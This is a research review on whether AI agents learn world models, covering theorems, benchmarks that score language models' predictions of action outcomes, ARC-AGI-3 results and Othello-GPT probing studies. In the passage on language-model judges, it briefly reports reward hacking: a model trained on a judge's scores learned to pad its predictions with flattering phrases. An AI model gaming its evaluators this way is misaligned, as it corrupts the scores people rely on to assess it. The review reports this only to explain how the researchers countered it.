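Harwood and colleagues consider the goals in Theorem 1 unnatural. Hardly anyone wants an agent to make a certain transition at most 15 times in 50 attempts. They also say that succeeding at these goals amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. If they are right, the theorem assumes most of what it proves. This objection is stronger against Nayebi's bets, which are explicitly tests of prediction.

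Richens and colleagues could reply that an agent competent at all goals up to some depth must be competent at these too, and that other sets of simple tasks probably lead to the same result. This reply works if the agent is that general. The theorem assumes that it is, so testers of an actual agent still have to show that its competence at ordinary tasks extends to unusual ones, which is the coverage premise again.

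In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), including Richens, assume less competence. They consider agents that can carry out a set of short-term intentions expressed in language, such as picking up an orange block, and prove that such agents must have a partial model of their environment, covering the situations and actions relevant to those intentions. A robot arm that reliably picks up any block with nothing on top of it needs a model of what happens when it grasps such a block, but not of what happens when it knocks over a tower. This conclusion is more plausible for existing systems, although "have" means no more here than "contain" does in Theorem 1.

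Language models accept goals in words, so anyone could test them on the goals used in the proof, but Richens and colleagues ran their procedure only on the small agents in their experiment. Success rates on ordinary tasks are a poor substitute for such a test, because Theorem 1 requires a limit on the agent's failure rate, relative to the best possible agent, for every goal in the family. If an agent reaches a goal 60% of the time, its failure rate for that goal is at most 0.4, since even the best possible agent can't do better than 100%. But a benchmark average can be high even if the agent never reaches some of the goals.

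In the planning study by Huang and colleagues, larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at predicting where whole sequences of actions could lead, which is also a reason to doubt that competence at short tasks extends to long ones. Khetarpal and colleagues treat inaccurate predictions, including hallucinations, as an obstacle to using language models for planning. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, asking a language model to predict the results only of actions that seemed feasible led to higher rewards than using it as a full world model. This shows that restricting the predictions was useful, but it doesn't measure how much of the transition function the language model had right.

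A language model working as an agent can also succeed by trial and error, running a command, reading the error message and trying something else. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, and an agent that can recover from mistakes may need little advance knowledge of what its actions do. The goals in Theorem 1 rule this out by making the first move decisive. Success at tasks that allow repeated attempts is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than success at tasks where the first mistake is final.

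Even if a system met every condition, it might be unclear which part of the system contained the model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as implicit and fragmented, with parts in the prompts, the language model's weights, stored documents, tools and the code that controls the agent. Theorem 1 treats all of this as one policy. If the agent consults a manual or runs a simulator before its first move, the transition function that an observer recovers may come from the manual or simulator, and the language model may contribute little more than the ability to use it.

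### Causes, counterfactuals and changed environments

Theorem 1 is about an agent that faces new goals in an environment that stays the same. The table recovered for the line gives the current result of R at 3, but not the result if someone built a wall between 3 and 4. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be able to work that out.

To adapt to changes, an agent may need to know which parts of a state cause which. Suppose the state of a computer system records whether a server is running and whether its lamp is lit, and the two always agree. After a restart command, both are on with probability 0.9. The transition function is the same whether the server lights the lamp or the lamp's circuit switches on the server, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which is true. If the bulb burns out, the server will keep running in the first case and stop in the second. The agent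 would have to know the difference if removing the bulb were one of its actions, because the result would then be part of the transition function. Richens and colleagues prove the general point for a state with two variables, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that do adapt. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the idea behind it. If an agent can keep achieving a result while other things in the world change, it must know how the result depends on its immediate causes. It must also know what affects those causes, and so on back through everything that influences the result. This conclusion is stronger than Theorem 1's, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the agent performs well under a large set of changes to its environment.

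Nayebi adds that an accurate transition function doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that on another slippery line, L and R each work half the time, and an agent at 3 has just tried R and slipped. In one version, the whole floor is icy at some moments and dry at others, so L would have failed too. In another, each direction has its own independent chance of failure, so L would have had a 50% chance of working. Both versions have the same transition probabilities, and an agent could reach every goal equally well in either without knowing which one it was in. Without chance, as on the ordinary line, the transition function does determine what would have happened, because each action in a given state has only one possible result.

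## How language models are tested on the outcomes of actions

Researchers can ask a language model directly what an action will do, instead of inferring its expectations from its choices. They have built many such tests in simulated households, on websites and at the command line. What these tests show depends on how researchers score the predictions and which actions they ask about.

### The history, the action and the predicted observation

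In a text environment, an agent exchanges messages with a program. The agent sends an action, such as "open drawer 2", a click on a button or a shell command. The program replies with an observation, such as the contents of the drawer, the next web page or the command's output. To test a language model, researchers give it the exchange so far and one further action, and the model writes the observation it expects:

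ôₜ₊₁ = f(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ).

They then compare this with the real observation, oₜ₊₁.

An observation usually reveals only part of the state. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, an agent has to open a closed drawer to find out what is in it, so nobody could predict the contents from the history alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, therefore gave the predicting model a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and in SciWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments. They could not do this in WebShop, an imitation shopping site, where a model has to guess which products a search will bring up. A model may predict wrongly there only because it doesn't know the shop's stock.

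### A well-worded prediction of the wrong effect

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld is holding a cold apple at an open microwave and sends the command "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". The program prints, "You heat the apple 1 using the microwave 1." The apple is now hot, and the agent is still holding it.

One model predicts "You put the apple 1 in the microwave 1." This matches the environment's style, including the odd phrase "the apple 1", and would be a sensible reply to a different command. It is wrong here because it describes the apple being moved but not heated. Another model predicts "Apple 1 is now hot", which describes the correct effect but doesn't use the environment's wording.

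| Prediction | Exact match | Word overlap | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| You put the apple 1 in the microwave 1. | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Apple 1 is now hot. | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

Both predictions fail exact match. The wrong one scores much higher on word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences. Only a comparison of states, which checks which facts the action changed, correctly separates the right prediction from the wrong one. It requires access to the program's internal state and a model that reports its predictions as facts. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) meets both requirements by having models list each changed field with its new value and using a program to compare the list with the output of a simulation engine.

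Researchers can also use another language model as a judge. Che and colleagues used one to decide whether a prediction correctly described how the action changed the environment, which should separate the two predictions about the apple. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) used a judge that is given the real observation and rates each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The score is the average of these ratings, scaled to 100. If the lowest rating counts as zero, a prediction rated lowest for factuality and highest for everything else would score 80. Such a judge would probably lower some of the other ratings too. But all three judges that the Qwen Team compared rated factuality lowest and format and consistency highest, so the average overstates how well models predict effects.

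Judges also have biases that a model can learn to exploit. When the Qwen Team used a judge's scores as rewards in training, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. The researchers then based a tenth of the reward on programs that checked the answers. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the action determines the output, as when a command prints a file, but to accept any plausible process number or timestamp.

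### Scores before and after training

*From Word to World* reports percentage exact-match scores for models given no examples of an environment's replies, models given three examples, and a small model trained on recorded runs. The environments include TextWorld, a text adventure, and StableToolBench, which consists of calls to online services.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
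|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

Li, Wang and colleagues think the examples helped because the models already knew something about how these environments behave and quickly adapted that knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from the examples how the environments' replies are worded. A model can't learn much about kitchens or laboratories from three examples, yet GPT-5's score nearly doubled in ALFWorld and nearly quadrupled in SciWorld. The low scores without examples are therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 did not know what the actions would do.

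The trained model learned from 40,000 GPT-4o runs in each of ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 in WebShop. Its near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld show that a model with 7 billion parameters can learn to imitate a small, rule-governed environment. They provide little evidence of how well language models predict the outcomes of actions without such training.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* covers more practical tasks. Its 2,170 questions come from runs in which strong agents used software tools, search engines, terminals, code repositories, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The Qwen Team's largest model, trained on these kinds of environment, scored 58.71, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the model it started from. Scores varied much more between domains, and the best was 68.49 in software engineering but 37.82 in search, where predicting a result requires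 knowing what is on the web.

The Qwen Team also ran the last stage of training on terminal data alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points for terminals, but also by 11.8 for search, 11.5 for software engineering and 5.0 for tool calls. The researchers conclude that the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions. It may also have learned what the judge scores highly, since the same five criteria applied in every domain and the improvements in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps.

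### Familiar environments and actions that change nothing

A model may do well on a published environment because its training data included transcripts or descriptions of that environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's older puzzles, which encode colours as numbers. Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct code, with 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the puzzles.

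Changing the layout only partly rules out memorisation. The trained model in *From Word to World* still simulated ALFWorld well in homes with new floor plans and new types of room, so it had not just memorised the old ones. But microwaves heat food in every version of ALFWorld and in most of the text on the internet, so the model may be recalling that rule. To test whether a model follows the rules of the environment it is given, a tester could state that the microwave cools food and ask what happens to an apple placed inside.

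Questions about actions that change nothing can also inflate a score. When Che and colleagues ran an untrained agent in ALFWorld without a list of legal actions, 98.38% of its steps executed no action. On questions drawn from those runs, a program that always predicted no change would be right at least 98.38% of the time. The Qwen Team removed steps that changed nothing from its training data for phones, websites and desktops because they teach a model to copy the previous screen. *World Agent* scores only the facts that changed, so a model gets no credit for copying the previous state.

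### When predictions build on predictions

In the tests described so far, the model sees the real history before each prediction. In a rollout, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

This is only a rough guide, because an early error can put the model in a situation unlike any in its training and make further errors more likely, while some errors disappear. Suppose the agent on the line stays put when it tries to move past an end. A model that wrongly places it at 2 instead of 3 will be right again after three more Rs, because the agent ends at 5 either way.

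Li, Wang and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks in an environment simulated by the trained model. They then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment and divided the success rate of these replays by the same agents' success rate when working only in the real environment. Across seven agents, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

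These ratios are better than the one-step scores would suggest. With an exact-match rate of 70.6%, the trained model would get five steps in a row right in TextWorld only about 18% of the time. Many of its mismatches were probably differences of wording, and others may not have mattered to the task. But the ratio is also lenient, because a replay tests only whether the actions work. On the line, four Rs take the agent from 1 to 5 even if the simulation got every intermediate position wrong. The ratio also doesn't compare individual tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 in ALFWorld because it completed 7.69% of tasks in both conditions, but these may not have been the same tasks.

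The quality of rollouts also depends on which agents' behaviour the model learned from. In SciWorld, a model trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's runs gave a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that takes actions GPT-4o would not. Training on 1,000 runs from each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised the ratio to 0.81. In WebShop, the ratio was low largely because the model invented search results. Starting the rollout with real results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

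*World Agent* scores predictions directly throughout a rollout. Eight models predicted, stage by stage, how small simulated worlds would develop. The score is the F1 from the word-overlap example, computed over changed fields instead of words. When the models had the rules in writing, their average score fell from 0.68 at the first stage to 0.44 at the last. When they had only brief descriptions of the rules but chose actions and saw the true result after each one, the average fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39. When asked for a single forecast 48 time units ahead, they averaged about 0.15.

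Models that had neither the full rules nor any feedback scored between 0.03 and 0.15 over whole rollouts. These scores don't establish Chen, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on the text of the rules and have not really mastered how the worlds work, because the missing details may be impossible to infer. If a description says that a stove warms a room but not by how much, even a perfect reasoner can't give the temperature. The models scored much higher, between 0.28 and 0.50, at predicting which rules would take effect.

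### Actions that nobody took

A recorded run contains only one action at each point, and a competent agent's action is often easy to guess from the history. A model can then predict the next observation without using the action. Suppose every recorded walk on the line goes straight from 1 to 5. A program that always adds one to the position would predict every recorded outcome correctly, but it would wrongly predict that L takes the agent from 3 to 4.

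To detect this, a tester has to try different actions from the same state. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose such a test for embodied models, which predict what a robot's movements will do. They change an action u slightly, by δu, and calculate how much the change alters the outcome:

Δ = f(s, u + δu) − f(s, u).

If Δ̂ is the difference the model predicts, its error is ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖. The same measure can be applied to the line, where replacing R with L at position 3 makes the agent end at 2 instead of 4, so Δ is −2. The program that ignores the action predicts no difference and has an error of 1. A program that always places the agent one position too far to the right predicts 5 and 3, so its error is 0 although both positions are wrong. The measure isolates the effect of the action, so a tester still needs an ordinary accuracy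 score.

Gaggar and colleagues trained the part of a robot model that predicts movement on 100,000 interactions, collected in three ways. A version trained on expert demonstrations and a version trained on similar demonstrations with random noise added to the actions predicted states about equally well. But the version with noise predicted the effect of changed actions about 16% better for pushing a cube and about 48% better for inserting a peg, a difference that could not be seen from ordinary accuracy. They ran the experiment in simulation because the test requires returning to exactly the same state, which is hard with a physical robot. This should be easier in a text environment, where a program can save and restore its state, though the published figures do not cover language models.

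*World Agent* asks language models what would have happened if they had acted differently, and uses its engine to compute the correct answers. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.49 on questions about what followed its actual actions but 0.32 on questions about what would have followed other ones, while Qwen-3.8 Flash scored 0.41 and 0.42. The worlds are deterministic, so a model that had the whole transition function could answer both kinds of question. GLM's lower score on the second kind suggests it was partly relying on something specific to the path it had taken, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

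### Predicting an outcome and using the prediction

A model that predicts well may not use its predictions when choosing an action. Che and colleagues trained a third copy of Qwen2.5-7B with rewards decided by a coin toss, in addition to the two that learned to predict true and mismatched outcomes. The table gives the results in ALFWorld when the agents had a list of legal actions.

| Rewards in training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
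|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| For true outcomes | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| For mismatched outcomes | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| By coin toss | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

The coin-toss rewards contained no information about the environment, yet they produced almost three-quarters as much improvement in single attempts as rewards for true outcomes. All three trained copies weighed more alternatives and got stuck less often. The share of steps spent repeating the same cycle of observations and actions fell from 24.69% without training to 1.92% with coin-toss rewards. If Che and colleagues had compared only the first two rows, they might have credited the whole improvement to better prediction.

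In a comparison of the agents at 710 fixed decision points, the copy trained on true outcomes favoured the true next observation over a false one more strongly than the copy trained on mismatched outcomes did, typically by a factor of nearly 10,000. But after reasoning at length, the two copies chose similar actions.

In one run, an agent trained on mismatched outcomes was holding an apple in front of a microwave. It reasoned that the microwave would not heat the apple because the apple was not inside, considered the stove, and then gave the command to heat the apple with the microwave anyway. The command worked and the agent completed the task, but this success was not evidence that it had predicted what the command would do.

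*From Word to World* tests a more direct use of predictions. An agent in WebShop can't undo a purchase, so the researchers had it simulate checking out first and buy only if the trained model predicted success. With up to fifty of these checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.36% to 36.70%. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.73% to 33.33% with up to two checks, but only to 25.60% with up to fifty. The predictions influenced the agent's decisions, because the procedure made the purchase depend on them. But being told to keep looking may help an agent even when the prediction is uninformative. Comparing the trained model with a simulator that blocked purchases at random, at the same rate, would show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

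### ARC-AGI-3 and games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can find out what its actions do. It consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, in which the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player could discover in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, published 25 games and kept 110 private. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them finished.

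An agent scores (h/a)² on each level, up to a cap, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the agent takes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four frontier models. Solving only the first level of every six-level game at the human pace would have earned 4.8%, so these models were either failing the introductory levels or solving them very inefficiently. But a score of zero did not prove that a model could not learn a game. On a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness, a program that manages a model's memory and tools. Researchers had designed this harness with other public games in mind. On another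 game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

The foundation concludes that difficulty seeing the grid did not hold frontier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on perception rather than planning. The paper's comparison includes agents that run on a single graphics processor, so the bottleneck may differ between small and large models. A low score can also have causes other than ignorance of the rules. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of discovery games, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to beat one game even when the researchers told it the rules.

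Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC Prize's results list, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored about 30 points lower in the standard setup, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize had found a similar gap for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% in the adapted setup and 62.7% in the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% on the list.

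Luck can't explain such results, because the foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it less than once in 10,000 attempts. Memory of published solutions is also an unlikely explanation, because the official scores come from private games, though the foundation admits a small risk of leaks. An agent that solves unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people must have learned a good deal about what its actions do in those games.

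Astra need not have learned all the rules, just as an agent can reach 5 on the line without knowing what L does. Its notes are further evidence that it learned rules in a general form. ARC Prize found that it described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording the state and planning moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic world models. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is.

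### The gap between the two setups

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The setup adapted to OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Preserving this material seems to matter more than reasoning effort at each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard setup.

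OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six once it could retain its reasoning. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepts such settings if they are available to all of a company's customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes his concern that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

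Several explanations fit the gap between the two setups, which makes it hard to tell what the model represents. In the standard setup, the model may discover a rule and then lose it by leaving it out of its notes. Or it may keep the rules but lose track of the current state of the game, much as the taxi network lost track of its position on an accurate map. In the adapted setup, it may be looking up what happened after similar moves without ever forming a general rule. Outsiders can't see the retained reasoning, so they can't use it to decide between these explanations.

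The scores also don't measure how large the difference in play was. An agent that solved every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%. An agent that failed the last level of every six-level game but matched the baseline on all other levels would score about the same (15/21, or about 71%). The first agent might know all the rules and waste some moves, while the second might be missing a rule it needs for the last level.

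### Controls that would strengthen the evidence

The most useful addition to a game score would be a set of prediction questions after each level. A tester could put the game into states the agent never visited and ask what several actions would do in each, including actions the agent didn't use in its solution. The agent would have to answer more accurately than a program that always predicts no change and a program that ignores the action. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered equally well in both setups, the gap between its scores would probably be because it planned or carried out its plans less well in one of them. If it answered worse in the standard setup, it had probably lost information about the game.

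*Schema* (2026) describes agents that write programs to represent unknown environments. This makes testing easier because a tester can run the program on as many untried actions as needed. The tester would also have to check that the agent relies on the program. If it does, reversing one rule in the program should change the agent's next move whenever that move depends on the rule. The same check applies to rules in an agent's notes.

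A tester could also change one of the rules without changing how the game looks. An agent that learned the old rule should at first make the mistakes that follow from it, then correct them once it sees different results. Giving the agent a new goal under the old rules would test whether it had learned more than a route to the original goal. The tester could also supply the rules, as in *DiG-bench*, to separate failures to discover rules from failures to use them.

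Including changes that should not affect the outcome also helps. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, asked language models how much pulley systems would multiply a person's force. The models' estimates were only slightly better than chance when the researchers required an exact answer, but they varied with the number of ropes and pulleys and not with rope thickness or ceiling height. When the researchers paired a working system with a collection of unconnected parts, the models picked the working one 84% of the time. Yet their explanations treated both systems as connected, so a tester who relied on the explanations would have missed that the models could usually pick the working system.

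## What probes and interventions add to behavioural tests

Even a well-designed prediction test usually leaves more than one explanation for a model's answers. Researchers with access to the model's activations can test some of these explanations directly by training probes to read facts about the domain from the activations, then changing the activations to see whether the output changes as expected. They developed much of this method on a small network that plays Othello. That work started from a behavioural result and has repeatedly led to new behavioural tests.

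### Othello-GPT's legal moves

In the board game Othello, Black and White take turns placing a disc on an empty square of an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

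In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) generated 20 million Othello games from random legal moves and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its 60 tokens stand for the squares where a player can place a disc, since the four centre squares are full from the start. The data include no statement that there is a board, that C4 is next to C5 or that there are two players.

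On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To find out whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves in Othello. This copy's error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%. It could not have been looking up whole games, because it had never seen one that began with C5. But different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and the copy may also have used rules of thumb that work after any opening.

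Checking only the most probable move misses part of the network's behaviour. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probabilities that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58, where sampling from these probabilities would produce an illegal move about one time in fourteen.

### Finding a board in the activations

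Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Linear probes, which compute weighted sums, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute more complicated functions, were wrong 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer. When trained on the activations of an untrained network, probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 25% of the time.

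A powerful probe may calculate the board itself instead of finding it in the activations, as Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. It could learn to do this even if the activations contained only a compressed record of the moves. The comparison with an untrained network reduces this worry but does not remove it, because training might make the record of moves easier to use without creating a representation of the board.

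Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by relabelling each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then worked better than the more complicated probes had.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each square and move number | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
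| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

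c = m · t.

No weighted sum of m and t can give this product, for the same reason that no weighted sum of moves could detect the ends of the line. m and t each sum to zero over the two black cases (both 1 or both −1), and also over the two white cases. A linear probe for colour could still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the data. If it got all of those right and guessed the colours of the other squares, its accuracy would be about 76%, close to the 75% in the table.

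The linear probes for colour had therefore failed because of their labels, even though the network had a simple representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. So a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, and even a successful one may describe the information incompletely. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reconstructs the linear probes for all the squares from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. Someone who trained a separate probe for each square would miss this shared structure.

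Accuracy per square can also make an internal board look better than it is. An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and their best probes for it had an error rate of 9.4%, or about six wrong squares per board. That network scored zero for compression in the study by Vafa and colleagues, and its unreliable internal board may be part of the reason.

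### Changing the board and checking the moves

If Black opens with E3, the white disc on E4 turns black, and White can reply at D3, F3 or F5. If E4 were still white, White could play at C4, D3, E2, E6 or F5. No legal game leads to this second position, because Black's first move always turns a disc. If Othello-GPT bases its predictions on an internal board, changing E4 to white on that board should make the network predict the second list of moves.

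Li, Hopkins and colleagues made changes of this kind by adjusting the activations x in small steps until a probe reported the desired colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. They had to do this at five successive layers, because the network partly restored the original board after each change.

They tested the method on 1,000 boards that can occur in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors per board for the possible boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the edits, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so a list with any errors has at least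 two. At least 94% of the lists for possible boards and at least 97% of those for impossible boards must therefore have been entirely correct.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they removed a disc.

These results are much stronger evidence than accurate probes alone. The researchers trained the probe to predict only what was on each square, not which moves were legal. In the example, the edit would set E4 to white, and the network would have to compute that C4, E2 and E6 become legal. Success on impossible boards also shows that the network was not recalling legal moves from boards in its training data.

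Edits can also show which squares influence a prediction. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed each network's representation of one square at a time. In the network trained on random games, the prediction usually depended on the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned which moves good players choose.

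Most of this evidence concerns which moves are legal on a given board, not what a move does to the board. The closest evidence about effects comes from Nanda and colleagues, who trained a probe to identify the discs that the latest move had turned. When they removed this information for one disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not turned, and the average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. But both studies checked only the network's next prediction after an edit, not whether it could continue a game from the edited board for several moves.

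### Limits of probes and edits

A probe with enough parameters can memorise the right answers for its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), in which researchers assign arbitrary labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does well, it can memorise, and its success with the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the domain.

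A probe can pass this check even if the network does not compute the agent's position. On the line, a linear probe that receives the moves directly can calculate the position exactly. It has too few parameters to learn arbitrary labels for all 95 histories of five moves, so it would pass the check without any network. Researchers therefore also need to try the probe on the raw input and on an untrained network.

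A model can contain information that doesn't affect its output, as in the planning models that Emami and colleagues trained on optimal plans. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: those on occupied squares, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal only for the other player. They left for future work the question of whether these differences affect the network's predictions.

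They also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how far the activations changed from one move to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the network had never seen an illegal move in training, so the measure may have detected that the moves were unfamiliar, not that they broke a rule.

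Tests on language models face the same difficulties. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. But the sentence contains the word "above", so this could show only that the model had kept track of the word. They also report that opposite relations point in opposite directions in the activations. In the full activations at layer 24, the directions for "left" and "right" were nearly opposite, but those for "in front" and "behind" were only about 6 degrees from perpendicular, the angle expected of unrelated directions. These two became nearly opposite after the researchers kept only a few dimensions chosen to capture the relations.

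Tehenan and colleagues then added these directions to the activations and checked whether the model named the intended relation. A stricter test would check whether the model also infers a consequence of that relation. If a lamp stands just to the left of the book, and an edit moves the cup from the left of the book to the right, a model with a spatial layout should also place the cup to the right of the lamp.

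An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may have two mechanisms that can each produce the right answer. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time, where preventing only one would not have saved the house. An edit can also change more than the researchers intended. To detect this, Yetman describes a check proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which tests whether probes for other facts still give the same results after the edit.

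### Heuristics inside Othello-GPT

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but they don't show how it works out what is on each square. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that it probably combines many independent rules, each applying to a small part of the board. One rule is that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This is right if the new disc on A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But if the move trapped discs in another direction instead, the rule can assign squares to the wrong player until later layers correct the mistake.

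The network's estimates for a square often rose and fell from layer to layer, which is consistent with fallible rules adding up and cancelling out. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure.

Some of the rules they found are more than rules of thumb. A move is legal if the chosen square is empty and, in some direction, a line of one or more of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board, and together they are the rule for a legal move, written out for every square and direction. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 that detected 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly. Using a separate neuron for every pattern would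 be a long-winded way to apply the rule, but not a shortcut.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow rules about the board. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of the other neurons may follow longer rules, since checking a pattern of five discs takes more than four questions.

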